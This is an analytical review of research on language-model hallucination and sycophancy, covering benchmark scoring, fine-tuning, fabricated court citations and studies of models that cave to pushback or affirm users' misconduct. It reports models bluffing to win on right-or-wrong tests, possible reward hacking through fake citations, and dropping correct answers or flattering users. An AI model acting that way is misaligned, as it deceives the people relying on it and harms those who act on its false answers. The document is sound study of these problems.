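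A language model's design can make some errors unavoidable. For example, the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. It cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the "she" or "he" that determines the answer comes before the two words it uses. If the two cases are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

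Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as four tokens, not eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one D. Their preprint lists further causes of hallucination, including falsehoods in the training text, prompts unlike anything in that text ("What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?") and problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time, such as breaking a good cipher.

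The reduction covers nearly any cause of error, because anything that makes classification hard becomes a reason for hallucination. This breadth is both a strength and a weakness. Only the singleton bound predicts a hallucination rate from the training text, so the reduction can classify invented references as a type of error but can't predict how often they occur.

Errors can also build on earlier errors. In the bridge example, once the software has picked "34" after "19", the model computes every later probability as if 1934 were the year, and may go on to name an architect who was working then. It is unlikely to abandon the answer because, as Kalai and Vempala note, text that breaks off to admit "actually never mind, I have no idea" is rare in training data. But they doubt that writing one token at a time is a cause by itself. Because token probabilities multiply to give the probability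 of a document, a perfect predictor of tokens would also be a perfect predictor of documents. Errors arise when a real network can't determine, at an early token, whether a true continuation exists.

### Must a calibrated model hallucinate?

Despite its title, Kalai and Vempala's paper is consistent with the usual view that good calibration makes errors easier to spot, because its theorem concerns generative calibration rather than the ordinary calibration discussed so far. Generative calibration compares how often a model produces a statement with how often the statement occurs in natural text. Among statements that the model generates with a probability of about $z$, the average frequency in natural text should also be about $z$. The later papers use $\delta$ to test a weak version of this condition at a single threshold.

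The model that gives every birthday a probability of 1/365 is generatively calibrated, but it is nearly always wrong when it names a date. If post-training teaches it to reply "I don't know" instead, it stops hallucinating but loses its generative calibration, because the source would have named a date. It can keep its ordinary calibration, since it can still answer 1/365 when a user asks for the chance that the date is 1 January. The theorem doesn't rule out a model that states well-calibrated confidence and never hallucinates.

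Kalai and colleagues support their claim about base models with OpenAI's GPT-4 results. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the results measure calibration on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and Vempala had already distinguished from generative calibration.

Giving up generative calibration doesn't necessarily stop a model from hallucinating. A model that gave 1 January as everyone's birthday would be badly calibrated and still almost always wrong. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, identify a simpler condition for hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's original setting, which has no prompts. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. All the training data in this setting is true, so a model can't hallucinate without innovating. A model that does innovate hallucinates with high probability, and adding more data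 doesn't prevent this if the model keeps innovating.

This result depends heavily on two assumptions, that true statements are rare among plausible ones and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. These assumptions fit facts such as birthdays, but not arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce a correct sum it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala set such systematic facts aside and find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about them.

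### Why post-training does not remove hallucinations

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise have to guess. It does so to some extent, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, and abstaining scores 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever it has any chance of being right. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, has an expected score of 1/365.

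Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some hallucinations, so bluffing may score higher than "I don't know" there too.

They also repeated OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison of two small models, and o4-mini again answered slightly more questions correctly, 20.6% against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. When they told the models that only correct answers earned credit and invited a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower score in the first comparison was therefore due to abstaining rather than to having less knowledge.

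The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but Kalai and colleagues infer the effect of the tests on models. Developers do choose data, architectures and training methods partly by benchmark scores, and right-or-wrong grading can also serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. But the paper did not change a test or a reward and then check whether the resulting models hallucinated less.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, came closer to testing the incentive explanation. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself, as when an answer looks well sourced but isn't. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, from base models to fully post-trained ones, and registered the predictions in advance. Some of the results fit the explanation:

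- The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after post-training.
- Asking for citations increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points.
- A scoring model that looked only at the surface of citations, never at whether the works existed, preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

If models fabricate because training rewards it, post-training should have increased fabrication most where the incentive was strongest. This was the most telling prediction, and it failed. Models that have simply learned to follow instructions might also produce citations on request, real or not. Naboulsi's own conclusion is "possibly, but not proven", and settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

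### Penalties for wrong answers

If the tests are at fault, the obvious remedy is to deduct points for errors. Plaut and colleagues used a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts $L$ points for an error. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$. With $L = 3$ the threshold is 75%. A guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. With $L = 0$ the threshold is zero, and the rule is the same as ordinary accuracy.

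Exams have long penalised wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues also want the penalty stated in the question itself, a format they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a model cannot adjust its caution to match, and developers who favour different penalties will never agree on which model is best. If it is stated, one model can do well at every penalty level by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high.

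Their case study tested four models on all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered both plainly and with a simple consistency check, in which it answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell of the table gives the average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
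|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the scoring was unstated, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the check. With a stated penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the check raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and also raised the other three models' scores.

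The middle column complicates the case for open rubrics, however, because the check also raised every score when errors were penalized but the prompt didn't state the penalty. The penalty alone is therefore enough to make the check worth adopting. Stating the penalty has a separate benefit. Without the check, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

Kalai and colleagues report that the check helps at every stated penalty, including zero. The result at zero isn't evidence about abstention, though, because there they replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. They would have scored higher by never answering, so they still guessed far too often even when told the penalty.

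Real conversations are harder, because users rarely say how serious an error would be, and a model has to infer this from context. A made-up load limit for a lift could kill someone, while a made-up acronym is only a nuisance. Kalai and colleagues concede this, and also that grading every reply as right, wrong or an abstention leaves no room for a useful hedge such as "probably 1934". Better incentives also don't help a model that miscounts letters without any sign of doubt. Web search reduces how often a model must guess, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search fails.

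### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Another explanation is that the content of post-training may cause hallucination. Developers fine-tune a model on example answers, some of which contain facts it never learned in pretraining. Researchers had long suspected that this teaches the model to make things up, because it rewards the model for stating things it has no basis for.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the idea on a mid-sized Google base model. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts, spread over ten prompts with different worked examples. Then they fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts.

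The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and they harmed its accuracy only once it had learned them. When it was trained entirely on unknown facts and training stopped early, it still correctly answered 95.6% of test questions about facts it had reliably known before, compared with 55.8% after it had learned the whole training set. A model trained only on facts it already knew well stayed above 98% throughout. Across the experiments, learning unknown examples lowered overall test accuracy by about as much as learning known ones raised it.

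These results show that the harm occurs, but not why. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compared explanations by inventing places and teaching small open models which country each was in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random labels, such as Loc_fcfb42. After a million new facts, accuracy on old facts dropped by 39 percentage points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the random labels. If fine-tuning taught a general habit of guessing, the two drops should have been similar. Instead, a model that learned that Bergadena is in Greece might then place Milan there too.

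The new facts seem to overwrite old ones that the network represents in a similar way. Kaplan and colleagues largely prevented this by penalising the model during fine-tuning when its predictions drifted from those of an earlier copy of itself. In their main experiment, this cut the loss of old facts from about 15 percentage points to about 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well.

In these experiments, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right, so they measure forgetting and do not rule out learned guessing altogether. They do not test whether fine-tuning also makes a model more likely to attempt questions it could never answer correctly, which is closer to what users usually mean by hallucination.

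### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers claim that no improvement in training can eliminate hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any disagreement between a language model and a "ground truth" function that gives the correct output for every input. The paper shows that no language model can learn every function that a computer can compute, so any model used as a general problem solver will sometimes be wrong.

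Proofs of this type use a diagonal argument, which lists all possible models and defines the truth so that it differs from the first model's answer to question 1, the second model's answer to question 2, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong on at least one question. But this doesn't mean that a model is wrong often, or about anything a user would ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that the errors can be vanishingly rare in practice.

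A more basic objection is that these proofs require a definite answer to every question. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and Vempala also warned that their theorem does not make hallucination inevitable, since it concerns models that keep their generative calibration, which post-training can remove.

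The objection is correct but trivial, because a system that abstains on everything also never hallucinates. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore examines how large a class of questions a system can answer with a guarantee of no errors. For a practical model, this depends on how well it can tell which questions it will get right. More knowledge doesn't always make this easier. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can abstain, but a model that has learned some has to determine whether it has learned enough to answer.

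## How often do current models answer when they should say they do not know?

Published hallucination rates for recent models range from about 1% to more than 90%, even within the GPT-5 family. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) cites a rate of around 1% for this family on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, but reports a rate of 91% for GPT-5 on its own questions about research papers. Most of the gap arises because the tests differ in how obscure their questions are and in what they count as a hallucination.

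### A test that doesn't penalise abstention

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. Its questions come from authoritative academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. Models answer from memory, without web search, and a grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

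The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Abstaining costs nothing. The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator excludes right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. This is different from the share of its answers that are wrong.

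In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered 68 − 46 = 22% of questions wrongly. The other 10% were partially correct or not attempted. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all questions it did not get fully right, is 22/32, or about 69%.

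Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If $A$ is its accuracy and $W$ its share of wrong answers, then $A - W = 0.54$ and $W = 0.11(1 - A)$, so it answers about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Partial or not attempted | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
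| Right, as a share of right and wrong answers | 76% | 93% |
| Score if an error costs nothing | 68 | 59 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point (net score) | 46 | 54 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | 2 | 45 |

Which model is better depends on how serious an error is. Per 100 questions, Fable gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. The extra right answers outweigh the extra errors only if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.54 of the credit for a right answer. By the threshold formula for penalised scoring, an answer is worth giving at that penalty if it has at least a 35% chance of being right. Fable suits someone who wants leads to look up, even if two in three are false, but someone who will act on an answer without checking it should prefer Carbon.

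The hallucination rate alone is a poor basis for ranking models. Fable left ten in every hundred questions unanswered or only partly answered. If it had answered five of those correctly, its rate would have risen from 69% to 81% with no additional errors. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but is not among the top three on net score. Its accuracy can therefore be at most about 48%, so it must leave at least about half of the questions unanswered or only partly answered.

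Claude Opus 5.5 comes second on net score with 48. With 3,000 questions, its two-point lead over Fable 5.1 could be due to chance, but Carbon's six-point lead over Opus probably isn't. Artificial Analysis doesn't name the newer Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra among the leaders.

These scores can't be compared with older ones, because the questions have changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. The September 2026 figures from Artificial Analysis (2026) imply a net score of about 43 for Fable 5.1 on the old questions, compared with 46 on the new ones. Both sets are deliberately hard, so a 22% error rate here doesn't mean that 22% of Fable's everyday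 answers are wrong.

Artificial Analysis includes the benchmark in its overall ranking of models, with weights of 10% for accuracy and 5% for the hallucination rate. This is a small step towards what Kalai and colleagues ask for, because developers can now improve a model's position in the ranking by teaching it to abstain.

### Real sources, wrongly reported

A model can cite a real source and still misstate its contents. Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to catch this. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims.

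An automated judge then picks out individual claims, searches for the cited sources and reads them in full, including PDFs. It marks a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but said its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that don't change over time. In programming, where citations are rare, the judge looks for invented packages, functions and arguments, and fails the whole reply if it finds one.

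Fan and colleagues tested two of the strongest models with and without web search. The table gives the percentage of claims that failed, except for programming, where it gives the percentage of replies that failed.

| | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
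| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Opus did slightly worse on programming.

Search prevents invented sources much better than it prevents misreported ones. On research papers, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share with content the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus, faulty references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because titles appear all over the web, while a paper's details often appear only in its full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results.

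Short factual questions are different because a search result often contains the whole answer. With search, GPT-5 Thinking got 95.1% of SimpleQA right, which is close to the ceiling, since about 3% of the test's questions are faulty. Answering professional questions from retrieved documents is harder. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents.

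HalluHard's rates include more than confident falsehoods, because a true statement attached to the wrong paper also counts as unsupported. Without search, the instruction to cite sources also forces a model to recall them from memory, which few careful people would attempt. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 97% of references but only 88% of content decisions, in a sample of about 120 claims, all from the research questions. The models date from late 2025, so current ones may do better. These limitations don't explain the difference between the two kinds of failure, which was large for both models with and without search.

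### Errors that carry over

In the three subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later.

That range seems too low to explain the whole rise. Follow-up questions may also ask for finer detail, which is harder to get right. The programming conversations fit this explanation, because the rate in them fell over the three turns as the user moved from broad requests to narrow ones, such as fixing a single function.

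Letting a model reason before it answers sometimes helped. GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every level of effort, but it made more claims when it reasoned more, so its total number of errors probably rose.

### Answers that used to be right

Models make another kind of error when facts change. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the replies to 22 of the questions by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports mixed results. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims about sensitive subjects such as asylum support.

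Some chatbots presented outdated information, such as old policies or figures, as current. Several also gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. In a handful of cases, a chatbot gave clearly inconsistent answers when asked the same question again. These errors matter most when people ask about their rights or entitlements.

A test like SimpleQA cannot reveal outdated answers, because it uses only facts that don't change. Abstaining when uncertain may not prevent outdated answers, because a model is unlikely to be uncertain about last year's figure if nearly all of its training text gives that figure. It would have to recognise that this type of fact goes out of date, and then look up the current figure. Full Fact's 22 questions are too few to give a general error rate, but asking them daily is a good way to find answers that change when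 the facts haven't.

### Fabricated citations in court

In a 2023 case against the airline Avianca, lawyers who used ChatGPT for research cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the opposing side challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The case appears in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. He separates fabricated cases from false quotations and misrepresented law, much as HalluHard separates invented references from unsupported content.

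The database has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026).

This tripling doesn't show that models hallucinate more, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI in the same period. Charlotin generally counts only cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. The total therefore also depends on how often opponents and judges check citations, and excludes hallucinations that nobody noticed. The total is better evidence of harm and of how rarely some users check what AI gives them.

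*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge's order of 18 May against a lawyer whose clerk had found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the original rulings or misrepresented them, and fined the lawyer $1,000.

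### Knowledge and abstention as separate abilities

A model can know more than another and still be worse at abstaining when it doesn't know the answer. In the first results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), published in November 2025, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most accurate models, but Claude 4.5 Haiku, the smallest model in its family, had the lowest hallucination rate, under 30%. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high.

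Successive models show the same pattern. On the original questions, Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%), but it also had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). Wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Right answers rose by the same amount, so the net score didn't change.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. A model can therefore abstain much more often without answering fewer questions correctly.

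A model can be willing to abstain without knowing when it should. It could lower its hallucination rate by withholding answers at random, but Carbon must be more selective than that. Of its answers graded right or wrong, about 93% are right. If it skipped questions at random, it would have to be capable of about 93% accuracy on the whole test, and no model has exceeded 68%. We can't tell from the scores how selective it is, because we don't know how many of the skipped questions it would have got right. Asking it to guess on all of them, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini, would help to settle this.

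Fan and colleagues also tested when models fail to abstain, using 350 short questions. Some were about invented artworks and research papers. Others used the same wording for real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models abstained more often on the invented items and guessed more often on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title does not appear in the training text, while an obscure one appears just enough to make a guess seem worthwhile. Tests that use only invented items will therefore overstate how well models recognise their limits.

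## How sycophantic are current models, and how does it affect people?

Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model in SycEval and the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT. SycEval measures whether a model changes its factual answers when a user disputes them, while ELEPHANT tests how models reply to people who want personal advice. A single score therefore can't show how sycophantic a model is.

Researchers use "sycophancy" for at least four behaviours: adopting a belief the user states, dropping a correct answer when the user objects, validating the user's conduct or self-image, and overpraising the user or their work.

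### What experts count as sycophancy

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours they studied into types. Some behaviours concern the user's position (a factual claim or an opinion), and others concern the user as a person (their abilities, character or feelings). Either kind can be explicit, such as open agreement or flattery, or implicit, such as leaving out a counterargument. The table shows how many papers studied each type, and one paper can count in several cells.

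| | Factual claims | Opinions and values | Abilities and character | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

Research has focused on models that openly contradict a correct answer to agree with a user's mistake, probably because this type of sycophancy is the easiest to grade.

Ye and colleagues then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after pushback got the highest average rating. Behaviours concerning the user's position scored about the same whether they were explicit (1.13) or implicit (1.20). Among behaviours concerning the user as a person, explicit ones scored much higher than implicit ones. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, compared with 0.21 for conveying deference through tone.

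Of these experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. This is less informative than it sounds, because Ye and colleagues recruited people who had published on sycophancy or related topics, and 47 of them had written papers in the review. The experts' disagreement about which behaviours are sycophantic is more informative. Differences between the behaviours accounted for only about 18% of the variation in individual ratings, with the rest due to differences between experts and to chance. Averaging over 106 people gives a stable ranking of the behaviours, but two experts picked at random could easily disagree about whether a given reply is sycophantic.

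SycEval counted a switch from a wrong answer to a right one as sycophantic, but the survey did not.

### Agreeing with a stated belief

Suppose a user says they are an expert in mathematics, they think the answer is 0.987, and the model seems to be wrong. If the model agrees, it could be responding to the credential, the opinion or the accusation. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan and Tsur, 2026) tried to remove such pressure by presenting the question as a bet. For example, the user says they bet that humans have 12 ribs while a friend bet on 24, and asks who wins. The model has to reply "You" or "Friend".

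They took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and wrote four versions of each bet. The user was right in half of the versions, and the user's claim came first in half. They ran each version 50 times, for a total of 20,000 prompts per model. A model that merely lacked knowledge should make as many mistakes in the friend's favour as in the user's. The table averages their results over the two orders.

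| Model | Backs the user when the user is wrong | Backs the friend when the user is right | Bets the user wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 18.2% | 6.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 15.2% | 53.0% |
| Mistral Large | 6.0% | 15.4% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3.4% | 17.2% | 43.1% |

An unbiased model would decide 50% of the bets in the user's favour. Gemini and GPT-4o favoured the user, while Mistral and Claude favoured the friend. The order of the claims also affected the results, with Gemini backing a mistaken user in 12.5% of bets when the user's claim came first and in 23.9% when it came second. A test that always put the user's claim last would therefore have overstated Gemini's sycophancy.

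Ben Natan and Tsur also removed the bet and compared "Am I right?" with "Is my friend right?" The bias towards the friend disappeared, and all four models leaned towards the user, three of them significantly. The researchers suggest that some models overcompensate when agreeing with the user would harm someone else, and call this "moral remorse". But the permitted replies also changed, from "You" or "Friend" to "Yes" or "No", so a slight general preference for the word "Friend" would produce the same pattern.

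The percentages are also less certain than one might expect from 20,000 prompts. Ben Natan and Tsur used a sampling setting at which a model gives nearly the same reply every time, so the 50 repeats add little to the 100 questions. GPT-4o's three-point lean might well disappear with a different 100 questions. The design is still good and would be worth repeating on current models, since the four tested are all old.

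A user's stated view seems to have little effect on the substance of a model's answers about well-established science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that models did not shift towards false balance when users signalled scepticism about climate change, vaccines or evolution. But an accurate answer can still fail to change a user's mind. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models in several languages tend to bury their corrections of false statements in affirming and indirect phrases. In its study of 300 people, the structure and phrasing of a correction were related to how well it changed their beliefs. A grader that checks only whether a correction is present would not detect these differences in structure and phrasing.

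### Giving way to an objection

Objections have a much larger effect. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a study of how well AI models handle climate information, part of which tested how 15 models respond to pushback. According to *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, the models' accuracy did not change when users merely introduced themselves as climate scientists, policy advisers or climate sceptics.

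The researchers then challenged the models' correct answers, first with simple disagreement, then with claimed expertise and fabricated evidence (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). Every model backed down, and some denied that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change. Heath's *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

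Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 points, meaning that about one answer in three went from right to wrong. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection, which could be as mild as "I don't think that's right", so the first objection would account for roughly 25 to 28 of those points.

How much of this is sycophancy depends on how much a model should change its answer. A model that cannot check a fabricated study has some reason to take it into account. Even an objection without evidence carries a little information, because people presumably object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Ye and colleagues describe a 2025 definition by Atwell and others that allows for this. Under that definition, a model is sycophantic to the extent that it shifts towards the user's position more than a rational agent would after seeing the same evidence.

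For example, suppose an answer has a 90% chance of being right, and users object to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer is right is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.6} = 0.6$$

The model should become less confident but keep its answer. If the answer had a 99% chance of being right, that chance falls only to about 94%. A correct answer about the main cause of climate change surely starts in that range, so a model that reverses it after one unsupported objection is lowering its confidence far too much. However, the pushback test covered only correct answers, so it can't show whether the same models would accept a valid correction more readily than a false one.

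Ye and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's published data from real conversations, Claude's sycophancy rate was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back and 9% in the rest. Pushback may not be the cause of this difference, since people may argue more about the subjects on which Claude is most likely to agree with them, such as their own relationships. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their newer models are less sycophantic, but Ye and colleagues note that independent evaluation is still needed to establish whether this is true, and for which kinds of sycophancy.

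### Approving of what users do

Personal advice can rarely be checked against a correct answer, so researchers compare models' responses with people's. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

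The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, versions of Claude and Gemini, and open models from the Llama 3 family, on three sets of prompts. Another language model judged whether each reply explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do. The endorsement rate is the share of approvals among replies that either approved or disapproved.

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, human replies had an endorsement rate of 39%, and the models' average was 48 higher.
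- On 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the rate was 47%.

The paper's headline finding, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", almost certainly refers to a difference in percentage points. That would put the models at about 87% on general advice, more than twice the human rate of 39%. A relative increase of 49% would put them at only around 58%. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human baseline, including for the Reddit posts, where the baseline is 0% and a relative increase would make no sense. The 49 also matches the average of 48, 51 and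 47.

The rates count only replies that explicitly took a side, and most replies did not. The median model had 885 such replies to the general questions (about 29% of the total) and 1,432 to the harmful statements (about 22%). A rate of 47% on the harmful statements therefore corresponds to explicit approval of roughly one statement in ten. Cheng and colleagues still consider their measure conservative, because a reply that helps without objecting can also imply approval.

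The choice of human baseline also matters. According to a preprint of the same study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the human advice came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists, both of which may well be blunter than a friend would be. The forum posts have a 0% baseline because the researchers selected posts with a verdict against the poster, though some individual readers may still have taken the poster's side. Cheng and colleagues report that their results hold up when they use crowdworkers' judgements instead, but the norms are still largely American.

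ELEPHANT, from an overlapping team, also measures subtler behaviour: emotional validation, indirectness, acceptance of the user's framing and moral endorsement. It compares models' replies with crowdsourced human ones. OpenAI reported changes to reduce sycophancy when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but Ye and colleagues write that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Training a model to withstand factual objections may do little to reduce its sycophancy in conversations about personal matters, such as a family quarrel.

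### Excessive praise

Sycophancy became famous in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made it praise users too much, but researchers have measured excessive praise much less than agreement with users. Only 12 of the 70 papers in Ye and colleagues' review deal with explicit praise of a user's abilities, character or work. The rate of excessive praise is hard to measure because there is no standard for how much praise a business plan or a poem deserves. Researchers can instead keep the work the same, change only what the user says about it, and see whether the feedback changes. This doesn't show whether the original feedback was already too positive.

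Results on sycophantic agreement are a poor substitute for results on sycophantic praise, because a developer that has reduced one has not necessarily reduced the other. Ye and colleagues cite work by Vennemeyer and others which found that the two are separable inside a model, and that researchers can turn either up or down without changing the other.

### Effects on users

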